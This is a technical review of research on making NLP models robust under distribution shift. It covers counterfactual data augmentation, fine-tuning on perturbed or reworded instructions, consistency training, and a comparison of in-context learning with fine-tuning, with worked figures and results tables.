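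Suppose a is 0.25. Write u for the evidence from the edited robust features, v for the evidence from the unedited ones, and s for the evidence from the spurious ones (each is the features multiplied by their own part of μ and summed). Least squares then gives these outputs:

| Training | Output |
|---|---|
| Ideal | (u + v)/2 |
| No augmentation | (u + v + s)/3 |
| Incomplete edits | u/(1 + a) = 0.8u |

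Without augmentation, the output differs from the ideal by (u + v)/6 − s/3. The average of (u + v)² is 2 and the average of s² is 1, so the mean squared error is 2/36 + 1/9, or about 0.167.

With incomplete edits, the difference is 0.5v − 0.3u. The averages of v², u² and uv are 1.3125, 0.3125 and 0.1875, so the error is

0.25 × 1.3125 + 0.09 × 0.3125 − 0.30 × 0.1875 = 0.30

Augmentation nearly doubled the error. If each model predicts the label from the sign of its output, the ideal model is right on 84% of test examples, the model trained without augmentation on 76%, and the model trained on incomplete edits on 69%.

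For other values of a, the error with incomplete edits is 1/2 − a/(1 + a). This equals 1/6 when a is 0.5, so augmentation hurts if the edited features carry less than half of the squared robust signal. Joshi and He give a higher break-even point, about 0.767, because of a mistake in their appendix. The last step of the proof there treats the edited and unedited robust features as uncorrelated, but both follow the label, and an earlier equation includes their correlation. With the mistake, the error in the worked case would be 0.45. The correction makes incomplete edits less harmful than Joshi and He calculated, but their qualitative conclusion still holds.

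Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, analyse a similar model and call the problem myopia. They compare the direction of each model's weights with that of the ideal weights. When the robust and spurious signals are equally strong, their formula also puts the break-even point at one half. More generally, incomplete edits help when the ratio of unedited to edited robust signal is smaller than the ratio of spurious to robust signal. If the spurious features carried twice the squared signal of the robust ones, editing a third of the robust signal would be enough to break even.

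That may be why CAD has done better in sentiment analysis than in inference. Fan and colleagues suggest that relatively few features determine a review's sentiment, so editors change most of them. An inference label can depend on a verb, a number, a place, a negation or the structure of the sentence, and a minimal edit usually changes only one of these.

### Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

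Real language models are not linear, so Joshi and He also tested the prediction directly. They sorted the SNLI edits of Kaushik and colleagues by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa on one type at a time, using 700 original examples and their 700 edited versions. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. Each test set contained examples changed by one type of edit, together with their originals. These are the accuracies, in percent:

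| Training data | Insertions | Word swaps | Number changes | Negations | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 74.9 | 75.2 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Insertions | 79.3 | 67.8 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Word swaps | 68.6 | 79.7 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Phrase swaps | 76.4 | 77.1 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions helped the model with insertions and with deletions, which are insertions in reverse. On all other edits it did worse than a model trained on ordinary data, especially on negations, where it scored 14 points lower. The negation test has only 80 examples, so that gap is about 11 examples. When Joshi and He repeated the comparison with five different samples of training data, the gap was nine points. Training on phrase swaps helped most with other kinds of edits, probably because replacing a phrase can change almost anything in a sentence.

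The harm was smaller when edited examples made up a small part of the data. When insertions made up 10% of a 7,000-example training set, RoBERTa scored 77.3% on negations, the same as with ordinary data alone. But the benefit also nearly disappeared, with accuracy on insertions rising only from 78.1% to 78.9%. Results were also milder on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, where edits made up about 7% of the training set. Training on word swaps in BoolQ raised accuracy on number changes from 61.0% to 70.8%.

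If narrow edits are the problem, more varied edits should help. Joshi and He started with insertions alone and added one type of edit at a time. Accuracy on MNLI rose with the number of types. The training set stayed at 1,400 examples throughout, so this is good evidence that variety helps.

Collecting more counterfactuals doesn't necessarily add variety. On MNLI, CAD beat ordinary SNLI data only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, ordinary data kept improving the model while the benefit of CAD levelled off. For BoolQ, adding more CAD even lowered scores on questions from another dataset. New counterfactuals tend to repeat edits that workers already favour, whereas a new ordinary example can introduce any robust feature.

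The effect of CAD also depends on the model. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after training on CAD and 59.7% after training on ordinary data, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with CAD and 73.8% without it. Joshi and He think a stronger pretrained model can already learn the varied but scarce robust features in ordinary SNLI examples, which leaves less for CAD to add.

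### Editors can strengthen a shortcut

The quickest way to turn an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction is often to add "not". If many editors do this, "not" becomes a sign of contradiction. SNLI already had this bias, and Joshi and He found that it was stronger in CAD, where contradictions made up a larger share of the hypotheses with negation words. In their test on MNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, RoBERTa scored 55.7% after training on CAD and 63.3% after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

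Huang and colleagues had seen the same weakness in a test that adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase doesn't affect the correct answer, but it contains a strong cue for contradiction. RoBERTa did worse on this test when trained on CAD than when trained on ordinary data or on the 1,700 originals alone. A shortage of data cannot explain this result, because the extra examples made performance worse.

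CAD also strengthened the word-overlap shortcut. Among pairs whose premise contained more than 90% of the hypothesis's words, a larger share were labelled entailment in CAD than in the original data. RoBERTa scored below 10% on the HANS cases where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, whether it was trained on CAD or the original data.

### Edits aimed at a known shortcut

A researcher who knows the shortcut can choose edits that break it. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) did this for word overlap by swapping the subject and object in sentences from MNLI, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They paired each sentence with its inverted version and labelled the pair as not entailed. Some labels were wrong, since "the buyer met the seller" does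 entail "the seller met the buyer". Some sentences were also unnatural, but a program could produce the examples without human editing.

Adding 1,215 such pairs to MNLI's roughly 393,000 training examples raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on HANS pairs with high word overlap and no entailment. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Adding about 400 pairs worked almost as well.

Accuracy also improved on constructions absent from the added data, rising from 33% to 83% on non-entailed pairs with relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on those with prepositional phrases. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT had already learned a good deal about syntax in pretraining but had not learned to use it for inference, since MNLI contained few examples that required it. A few hundred inversions were enough to teach it to do so. Randomly shuffling the words did not help, so the model needed examples with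 informative syntax.

Part of the improvement came from BERT answering "not entailed" more often. On overlap pairs that were entailed, its average accuracy fell from 96% to 77%. Accuracy on the overlap cases, weighting entailed and non-entailed pairs equally, still rose from 62% to 75%, so BERT did become better at telling them apart. But across all of HANS, which also tests two narrower forms of the shortcut, accuracy rose only from 57% to 62%.

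Training on the inversions did not teach BERT to handle passive sentences. Accuracy rose only from 1% to 13% on pairs where the first sentence does not entail the second, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". On pairs where it does, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", accuracy fell from 100% to 67%. BERT may have learned from the inversions that changing the order of the two nouns changes who did what, which is false for passives.

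Variety helped here too. A half-and-half mixture of inversions and passives, 405 examples in all, scored 65% on HANS overall, compared with 63% for 405 inversions. The mixture was somewhat less accurate on non-entailed overlap pairs, where Min and colleagues emphasise that inversion alone was best, but it kept far more accuracy on entailed ones.

### Richer counterfactuals

Other researchers have tried to generate more varied edits automatically. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) relaxed the requirement that edits be minimal. It used versions of GPT-2, an early generative model, tuned on only positive or only negative text to write new reviews with the opposite sentiment. The models were constrained to keep the main concepts of the original review, such as "film" or "source material".

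To control for the amount of training data, they trained RoBERTa on 8,173 sentences in every condition and varied only whether 2,203 of them were counterfactuals. Their better version raised accuracy from 90.4% to 91.9% on Amazon reviews and from 77.9% to 78.7% on Twitter posts, while Yelp was almost unchanged at 94.8%. On film reviews that experts had edited to change the label, accuracy rose from 86.9% to 90.0%. Counterfactuals therefore helped even with the amount of data held constant, but they helped more on edited reviews than in new domains. Human counterfactuals, under the same control, reached 91.9% on Amazon and 80.3% on Twitter.

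Generating more of these counterfactuals kept improving accuracy on the expert-edited reviews, but accuracy on Amazon reviews levelled off. Removing the constraint on edits altogether lowered accuracy on nearly every test, and versions closer to the original generally did better. A counterfactual apparently has to differ enough from the original to introduce new wording but stay close enough to show what changed the label.

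*CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) searches a large collection of real text for passages that resemble the original but suggest the opposite label, then gives GPT-3 words from them to use in an edit. GPT-3 alone edited the hypothesis "My taxes are $135" by adding "not", but with the retrieved words it wrote "My taxes are probably over $135". Across the natural language inference data, GPT-3 alone produced about twice as many negation edits as the full system.

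They added about 9,500 counterfactuals to MNLI and fine-tuned DeBERTa. On HANS, accuracy rose from 68.2% to 72.6% with the full system but fell to 64.4% with GPT-3's unaided edits, as one would expect if repetitive edits strengthen shortcuts. Adding the same number of examples from WaNLI, a human-checked inference dataset, gave 70.9%. On SNLI, WaNLI did slightly better than the new counterfactuals, with 84.9% against 84.3%. The counterfactuals' advantage over other added data was therefore small and depended on the test. About 40% of them had the wrong label, though, so cleaner ones might do better.

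Dixit and colleagues reported larger gains for sentiment. Adding 1,700 of their counterfactuals to IMDb raised accuracy on SST-2, another set of film reviews, from 84.6% to 90.8%, while adding 1,700 human-written ones raised it to 88.2%. Their control for the amount of added data was weaker here. Adding Amazon film reviews instead lowered accuracy on SST-2 to 73.2%, so those reviews probably had some problem besides being ordinary data.

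### Making better use of the pairs

One could also keep the same counterfactuals and change how the model is trained. Ordinary fine-tuning treats an original and its edited version as two unrelated examples. Fan and colleagues added two penalties to the training objective. One treats the originals and the edited versions as separate environments and favours features that predict the label in both. The other penalises differences between the model's internal representations of an original and its edited version, but only in the part that has no effect on the predicted label.

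On MNLI, the penalties raised BERT's accuracy from 63.5% to 64.7% and RoBERTa's from 71.0% to 72.7%. The largest gain, 5.9 points, was in sentiment analysis, where RoBERTa had been trained on automatically generated counterfactuals. Its score rose to 87.5% but was still below the 90.3% it reached on the original reviews alone, so in this case the penalties repaired only part of the harm from the counterfactuals and gave no reason to use them.

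Fan and colleagues also report that CAD generally beat the same amount of ordinary data, even for BERT and RoBERTa on inference, which conflicts with the results of Huang and colleagues and of Joshi and He. RoBERTa scored similarly with CAD in the two later studies (71.0% and 70.0%), so their results seem to differ mainly in how well ordinary data worked. Huang and colleagues' comparison is probably the most reliable, since they used five samples of ordinary data and 20 training runs for each training set.

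### Counterfactuals from newer LLMs

LLMs have made counterfactuals much cheaper to produce. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) has an LLM edit the premise while keeping the hypothesis fixed, which should make clues in the hypothesis less predictive of the label, as it did for Kaushik and colleagues. *SALAD* (2025) uses LLM-written counterfactuals in contrastive training, which teaches a model to represent an example and its counterfactual differently. For natural language inference, it swaps entailment and contradiction but leaves out the neutral label. Dixit and colleagues had done the same because neutral examples were hard to distinguish from the others.

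With newer generators, augmentation still helps more on simple tasks than on complex ones. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) tested whether training with LLM-written counterfactuals made models more robust to human-written ones. It generally did on SIB200, a topic-classification dataset. On XNLI, a multilingual inference dataset, augmentation consistently reduced robustness in English, though training on several languages together improved robustness in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

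Such studies often compare training on the original data with training on the original data plus counterfactuals, so the augmented model also sees more examples. The extra data could explain some of the gains, but it probably doesn't explain the losses in English. *Macro* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison with an LLM, Gemma 3 12B, but evaluates it only on the original test set, which cannot show a gain under distribution shift. The evidence that generated counterfactuals can help more than the same amount of other data therefore still comes mainly from the 2022 experiments with encoder-only models. According to *COFFEQA* (2026), counterfactual augmentation for fine-tuning LLMs has received little attention.

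## Does training on perturbed text help large language models?

Training on perturbed text usually makes an LLM only slightly better at handling similar perturbations. Most of the robustness that fine-tuned models gain comes from ordinary fine-tuning. Training on many wordings of each task helps small models more, even on wordings they haven't seen, but some prompts still give much worse results than others.

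### Damaged instructions for writing code

Liu and colleagues tested perturbed training data on six code-writing models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Two of the six are CodeLlama-7B run at different numerical precisions. The researchers took 30,087 programming instructions with solutions and applied their nine perturbations to the instructions. They made 32 perturbed training sets by varying the type of perturbation, the share of perturbed examples and the size of the dataset. They then fine-tuned each model separately on each perturbed set and on the original data, producing 198 models.

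The evaluation used 161 problems from HumanEval and 427 from MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python problems. It measured pass@1, the share of problems for which a model's first program passes all the tests. These are the six models' average pass@1 scores on HumanEval, in percent. The perturbed training data and the perturbed test both mix all nine perturbations.

| Fine-tuning | Clean pass@1 | Perturbed pass@1 | Relative degradation |
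|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 6.2 | 78.2 |
| Original instructions | 30.9 | 26.3 | 12.8 |
| Perturbed instructions | 29.9 | 26.8 | 8.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning cut relative degradation by 65 points, and perturbing the instructions cut it by only another 4.6 points. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore accounted for over 90% of the improvement.

Even the 4.6 points overstate the benefit. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training on perturbed instructions raised accuracy on perturbed problems by half a point, or less than one problem out of 161. It lowered accuracy on clean problems by one point on average (Liu and colleagues put the usual drop at 1% to 3%). The gap between clean and perturbed scores shrank by 1.5 points, about two thirds of which came from the lower clean score.

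The half-point gain came almost entirely from CodeLlama-7B, which gained 3.9 points on perturbed problems at full precision and 1.7 at half precision. Three other models changed by at most 0.4 points. DeepSeek-Coder, the most accurate of the six, lost 2.8 points on perturbed problems and 1.5 on clean ones, so its relative degradation rose from 12.2% to 15.2%.

The base models did surprisingly badly. Sentence-level changes, such as putting the instructions into the past tense, lowered the accuracy of one small model, StarCoderBase-1B, from 15.3% to 3.4%. Typos and other character-level changes lowered it to 2.3%. A change of tense rarely hides what a program should do, so something else about the altered prompts, perhaps their format, probably caused the drop. Fine-tuning on any instructions fixed most of the problem. *LANTERN* likewise found that instruction-tuned models withstand perturbations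 better than their base models.

Fine-tuning also improved the style of the code. An automatic checker gave the fine-tuned models' programs an average of 6.67 out of 10, compared with 6.00 for the base models. Perturbing the training data made little difference to these scores.

### Which perturbations, and how many?

Liu and colleagues conclude that training on character-level or mixed perturbations improves robustness most, and that sentence-level training improves it least. They base this on relative degradation. The pass@1 scores of StarCoderBase-1B, in percent, suggest a different ranking:

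| Training instructions | Clean test | Character changes | Word changes | Sentence changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Character changes | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Word changes | 17.1 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| Sentence changes | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 |
| All nine perturbations | 20.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 |

Training on character changes cut relative degradation on character changes from 33% to 13%, mostly because accuracy on clean text fell. Accuracy on character changes rose by only 1.3 points, while accuracy fell by 3.2 points on word changes and 2.3 points on sentence changes. Sentence-level training kept almost all of the accuracy on clean text and beat character-level and word-level training on every test except character changes, where character-level training was 0.4 points better. Of the perturbed training sets, only the mixture matched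 or beat the original instructions on all three perturbed tests.

Training on a single perturbation sometimes failed to improve the model's score even on that perturbation. When Liu and colleagues trained the same model only on typos, it solved 16.8% of problems with typos, compared with 17.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Training on swapped letters lowered its score on swapped letters from 18.7% to 16.8%. Only training on changed capitals raised the score on the same perturbation, from 14.8% to 16.3%. These figures come from one small model and 161 problems, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

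The researchers also varied the share of perturbed examples from 0% to 100%. They recommend 50% to 70%, where relative degradation fell by up to 20 percentage points and clean accuracy fell by less than 5 points. But robustness did not rise steadily with the share, and it varied with the random choice of examples.

Liu and colleagues then fixed the share at 60% and varied the size of the dataset. Doubling it to about 60,000 examples reduced relative degradation by 25% to 35% in four of the six models, with little change in clean accuracy. Tripling it brought little further benefit for most models, and training on a quarter or half of the data gave worse results on both clean and perturbed problems. They did not double the clean data for comparison, so the benefit may come from more training rather than more perturbations.

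Liu and colleagues did not test whether training on one perturbation helps with a very different one. They tested models trained on a single perturbation only on perturbations at the same level. For example, they did not train a model on typos and then test it on synonyms. The models trained on the mixture had seen every kind of perturbation in the test. All the models date from 2022 or 2023, and the researchers acknowledge that larger ones may respond differently. They also perturbed only the task descriptions, not the names of functions and variables.

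### Repairing the instructions

One could also remove the perturbation before the model starts its task. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to do this against other remedies. They perturbed only the general instruction for a task, such as "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text", and not the texts. A perturbed instruction can be more harmful than a perturbed text because the same instruction precedes every text.

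The experiments tested two models, Llama 3 8B and the smaller Flan-T5 Large, on grammar, inference and sentiment classification. A search algorithm looked for the character edits or word replacements that reduced accuracy most, so the test is more like a deliberate attack than ordinary writing mistakes.

In the simplest remedy, self-denoising, the LLM corrects the instruction itself, guided by a few example corrections in the prompt. The researchers also repeated this up to five times, stopping when the instruction no longer changed. In a third version, they first fine-tuned the model to make corrections, using 2,900 pairs of damaged and clean texts.

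They compared self-denoising with three alternatives. Perplexity smoothing replaces important words with ones that make the instruction more predictable to a language model. Ensembling has the LLM write several versions of the instruction, runs the task with each, and takes a majority vote. Representation alignment trains the model so that its internal representation of a damaged instruction resembles that of the clean one.

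These are the relative degradations with each remedy, in percent, and the average reduction compared with no remedy:

| Remedy | Word replacements | Character edits | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 | 7.7 | – |
| Perplexity smoothing | 18.2 | 11.0 | −16.3 |
| Ensembling | 13.0 | 3.7 | 33.3 |
| Representation alignment | 11.3 | 5.3 | 33.8 |
| Self-denoising | 13.0 | 1.6 | 41.7 |
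| Repeated self-denoising | 12.5 | 1.5 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuned, repeated self-denoising | 7.2 | 3.0 | 59.2 |

Fine-tuned self-denoising performed best overall because it handled replaced words much better. The model was already good at correcting character edits without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning made it worse at correcting them. None of the remedies noticeably changed accuracy on clean instructions, because clean instructions need little correction.

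The fine-tuned version may have had an advantage in this test. Some of its training pairs came from PromptBench, the robustness benchmark that also supplied the test instructions, so it had probably seen similar edits. This concern applies less to self-denoising without fine-tuning, which also takes little compute when many inputs share an instruction, since the model needs to repair the instruction only once.

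### Noisy instructions for larger models

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) fine-tuned two sizes each of Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, with up to about 70 billion parameters, on about 123,000 general instructions. They perturbed between none and all of the instructions by deleting, shuffling, replacing or inserting words, or by adding misspellings. They then tested the models on three benchmarks with tasks that were new to them, applying the same kinds of noise to the benchmark instructions as in training.

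The benefit was small. These are the models' scores when the researchers perturbed every test instruction, in percent, on MMLU and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks:

| Model | MMLU, clean training → noisy training | BBH, clean training → noisy training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 68.9 → 69.2 | 50.6 → 53.8 |
| Llama 8B | 60.7 → 61.2 | 56.5 → 56.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 80.5 → 80.6 | 70.8 → 70.8 |
| Llama 70B | 71.4 → 72.8 | 70.1 → 70.8 |

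The largest gain, 3.2 points for Qwen 7B on BBH, recovered only part of the drop in score caused by instruction tuning. The base model had scored 54.9% before that tuning.

The third benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems, and its results under noise are hard to interpret. The Qwen 7B base model scored 12.5% when a quarter of the instructions contained noise but 42.7% when all of them did. More noise should not make the problems easier, so the scoring may have gone wrong for the mixed test sets.

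Models trained on noisy instructions lost little accuracy on clean ones. After training only on noisy instructions, Llama 70B's score rose from 78.1% to 78.6% on clean MMLU and fell from 82.3% to 82.0% on clean GSM8K. In a separate test, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words in every training instruction, and Llama 8B still did about as well on clean benchmarks as after ordinary training. They suggest the model can often work out the task from the rest of the input.

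A request to shorten a paragraph still makes sense with several words missing, because the paragraph is included. A programming instruction is often the only description of what the program should do, so changing a word can make the reference solution wrong and train the model on an incorrect example. This may explain why Liu and colleagues found clearer harm from training on perturbed text.

### Many wordings of the same task

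Users also phrase clean requests in different ways. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tested whether training on varied wordings helps with this. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen3 base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets, using either one or several templates (fixed wordings into which each example is inserted) per dataset. They then tested the models on 11 datasets with types of task and templates that were not in the training data.

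The smallest models benefited most. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with a reference answer. With the worst template for each dataset, Llama 1B scored 0.210 after training on one template and between 0.310 and 0.379 after training on several, depending on how the researchers combined them. Its average over all templates rose from 0.479 to about 0.53 when the researchers shuffled the templates together. Training on one template for five times as long brought only small gains, so extra training steps do not explain the improvement.

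Llama 8B was already less sensitive to wording, and shuffled templates barely changed its average. Its score with the worst template fell from 0.519 to 0.458. Across all methods, the gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40% to 57% of performance.

The results also depended on how the researchers combined the templates. A model updates its weights once per batch of examples. When a batch contained every wording of an example, the wordings pushed 57% to 64% of the weights in conflicting directions. Training this way gave Llama 1B its 0.379 with the worst templates, but it scored 0.608 with the best ones, below the 0.629 it reached after training on one template. The small models also did better with the worst templates when each batch used only one template than when the templates were shuffled together.

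### Training for consistent answers

Another approach trains the model directly to give the same answer to equivalent prompts. This could help because models are often able to answer a question but don't do so reliably. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models frequently get a question right but fail on an equivalent rewording, and often fail on the original but get the rewording right.

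A consistency loss adds a penalty for different answers to the usual training objective. In PPCL, one of the methods that Sadrieh and Štefánik tested, the model sees an original prompt and a reworded one, and training minimises

λ₁ × error on the original + λ₂ × error on the rewording + λ₃ × difference between the two outputs

The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set the importance of each part. The difference is between the probabilities the model gives to possible words in its answer. A related method, CoIN, compares the model's internal representations, pulling together those of equivalent prompts and pushing apart those of prompts that look alike but mean different things.

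Neither penalty reliably beat plain training on several templates. PPCL made the Llama models' outputs more consistent on held-out examples from the training datasets, but the advantage disappeared on new tasks. CoIN separated different meanings very well when the input included both the prompt and the answer, as in training. When the input was only the prompt, it did little better than other methods, and on the Llama models it did worse than the best of them.

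CoIN achieved the best average score on Qwen3-8B. Sadrieh and Štefánik used its recommended settings without tuning them, and better settings might improve its results.

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with a method that does not need correct answers to train on. It gives an instruction-tuned model several wordings of a question, takes the majority answer as the label, and trains the model to give that answer to every wording. A further loss moves the model's less confident predictions towards its more confident ones across the wordings. On 11 datasets, the method raised the average F1 (here a measure of classification accuracy) of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by 8.9 points, and the chance that two wordings would get the same answer by 11.6 points.

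Most of the improvement came from training on the majority label, which raised F1 by 8.4 points and agreement by 11.7 points without the further loss. Agreement can rise while accuracy falls if the majority is often wrong. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0 as agreement rose from 85% to 87%.

Hejabi and colleagues trained the model on five or ten wordings and tested it on five others, and accuracy and agreement generally improved. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, F1 rose in 74 of 80 pairings. But they compared these results with the model before training. Comparing them with a model trained on one wording with the same majority labels would have shown how much of the gain came from learning the task. The tests also covered only classification and included no typos or other noise.

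Consistency is harder to define for longer answers. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) criticises existing losses for treating an answer as a single object, when perturbing the prompt may affect only some parts of it.

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, suggest a lighter correction. They found that perturbations can systematically shift the outputs of parts of the network, and they use a short round of fine-tuning to remove this shift. According to their analysis, this helps only under certain conditions.

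### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and an algorithm makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. A popular version, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers in the same group. Researchers can therefore group answers to equivalent prompts and reward the answers that agree with each other.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trains a system that looks up documents before answering, and rewards it when its answers to paraphrased questions agree. The information in its answers was more consistent than that of a model rewarded for matching a reference answer (59.3% against 47.5%). Its accuracy was higher when an LLM judged the answers (59.0% against 52.0%) but much lower when measured by word overlap with the reference (23.5% against 37.4%). The LLM's judgement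 is probably fairer, because the comparison model was trained to maximise a similar kind of overlap, but the claim of higher accuracy depends on that judgement. Since the method trains on paraphrases and targets consistency across them, these results do not show robustness to other kinds of change.

A model rewarded only for agreement among its answers could get a perfect score by giving the same vague reply every time. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) therefore adds a reward for informative answers and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

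Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can make a model less robust. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared versions of OLMo-2-7B with and without additional training of this kind. The version with the additional training was more accurate on clean problems but less accurate when the prompt also contained an irrelevant task, such as a logic puzzle. The paper suggests that the training made the model more persistent, including on the wrong task.

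Training on distractions might prevent this, but a fair test should use distractions unlike those in training. *Seirênes* (2026) trains a model on distractions that change as the model improves. Its evaluation includes restructured mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions on other subjects with irrelevant text generated by a separate LLM.

### Frontier models

None of these studies trained a frontier model on perturbed text, and no public test seems to compare a frontier model with and without such training. Outside researchers have neither the weights nor the training data for most of these models. Romanou and colleagues measured the robustness of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 but did not test any remedy that changes the training data.

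Their results suggest that such training could still be useful. The worst word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only about a point less than that of an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Some pairs of perturbations also lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on MMLU by up to about 45%, far more than either perturbation did alone. Liu and colleagues applied only one method to each training example, so training on even their mixed data would not have taught a model to handle several kinds of perturbation in the same prompt.

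## Do demonstrations make a model more robust than fine-tuning does?

Prompted models usually lose less accuracy under shift than fully fine-tuned ones, but this advantage shrinks or disappears when both methods use the same model and examples. Adding demonstrations to a prompt tends to raise accuracy on ordinary and shifted inputs by similar amounts, so the demonstrations contribute little robustness.

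The claim that in-context learning is robust can mean that a prompted model loses less under shift than a fine-tuned one, or that demonstrations make a prompted model more robust than it was zero-shot. Suppose the film magazine's fine-tuned model scores 92% on film reviews and 78% on kitchen reviews, while an LLM with eight demonstrations scores 86% and 80%. The fine-tuned model loses 14 points and the LLM loses only 6. But if the LLM already scored 85% and 79% zero-shot, also a 6-point loss, its robustness comes from something other than the demonstrations, perhaps its size or pretraining.

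### Large prompted models against fine-tuned ones

Awadalla and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning across more than 350 question-answering models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some models on all of SQuAD's training data and others on 16 to 1,024 examples, and prompted others with zero, one or four demonstrations. They tested the models on SQuAD and on 15 other datasets, whose sources include news articles, film plots, medical articles and school science textbooks. To measure effective robustness, they plotted average F1 on the other datasets against F1 on SQuAD and drew the line through the fully fine-tuned models.

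Prompted models lay well above this line, with or without demonstrations, but they weren't necessarily more accurate. The best fully fine-tuned model beat the best in-context one by more than ten points on SQuAD, and the two scored about the same on the other datasets. The fine-tuned model would therefore still have been the better choice for a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions.

How the researchers adapted a model affected its robustness more than the model's design did. Encoder-only and generative models were equally robust when fine-tuned to mark the answer in the passage, and larger BERT and GPT-2 models were not reliably more robust than smaller ones. Updating only a small part of the weights and using two training methods designed to improve robustness also made no noticeable difference. But models that learned from a few examples to write out the answer kept some of their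 zero-shot robustness. GPT models' SQuAD scores rose and their effective robustness fell as the number of examples increased from 16 to 1,024.

The zero-shot models were above the line too, so little of this robustness can be credited to demonstrations. Part of the advantage also follows from the choice of SQuAD as in-distribution. A zero-shot model has not been tuned to SQuAD, so it has no special skill there to lose on other datasets. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, only GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT model kept the advantage.

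Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, which compared GPT-3, prompted with 16 demonstrations, with fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa. One test used QQP, a dataset for judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and PAWS, a challenge set in which shared words are misleading. RoBERTa fell from 89.0% on QQP to 39.5% on PAWS, while GPT-3 fell only from 83.5% to 73.7%. On natural language inference, GPT-3 scored 2.3 points lower on HANS than on MNLI and RoBERTa scored 12.0 points lower, but RoBERTa still scored higher on HANS, at 77.1% against 75.3%. The survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) adds that GPT-3 still did much better on HANS cases where word overlap gives the right answer than on cases where it misleads.

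### The same model and the same examples

GPT-3 is hundreds of times larger than RoBERTa, so its smaller losses could come from its size. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, removed this difference by using seven sizes of OPT, a family of open language models, for both methods. Each model received 16 examples from MNLI or from RTE, a smaller inference dataset, either as demonstrations or as fine-tuning data. The researchers repeated this with ten sets of examples and tested the models on the word-overlap cases in HANS. These are the leads of fine-tuning over in-context learning on HANS, in percentage points, for models of the same size:

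| Parameters | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | 0 |
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 1 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

The smaller models were close to guessing with either fine-tuning or demonstrations, so their similar scores mean little. Fine-tuning was clearly better at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. At 30 billion the two methods were about equal, so it is unclear which would do better with a larger model. Neither method was reliable. With MNLI demonstrations, the largest model did well on HANS in only four of ten runs, and on QQP only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the more common answer.

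The same experiment can reproduce the older conclusion if a large prompted model is compared with a small fine-tuned one. The prompted 30-billion-parameter model beats the fine-tuned 125-million-parameter model by 11 points with examples from RTE and by 7 with examples from MNLI. Prompting's advantage disappears when both methods use the largest model.

Fine-tuning also lets researchers save several versions of a model during training and keep the best. The table uses the versions that scored best in-distribution. When Mosbach and colleagues instead kept those that scored best on HANS, much smaller models generalised well. Of ten models with 2.7 billion parameters fine-tuned on examples from RTE, seven did at least as well on HANS as on RTE. But a developer can select versions this way only with labelled examples of the shift. The paper's main charts use this selection, so they make fine-tuning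 look better than it would without those examples.

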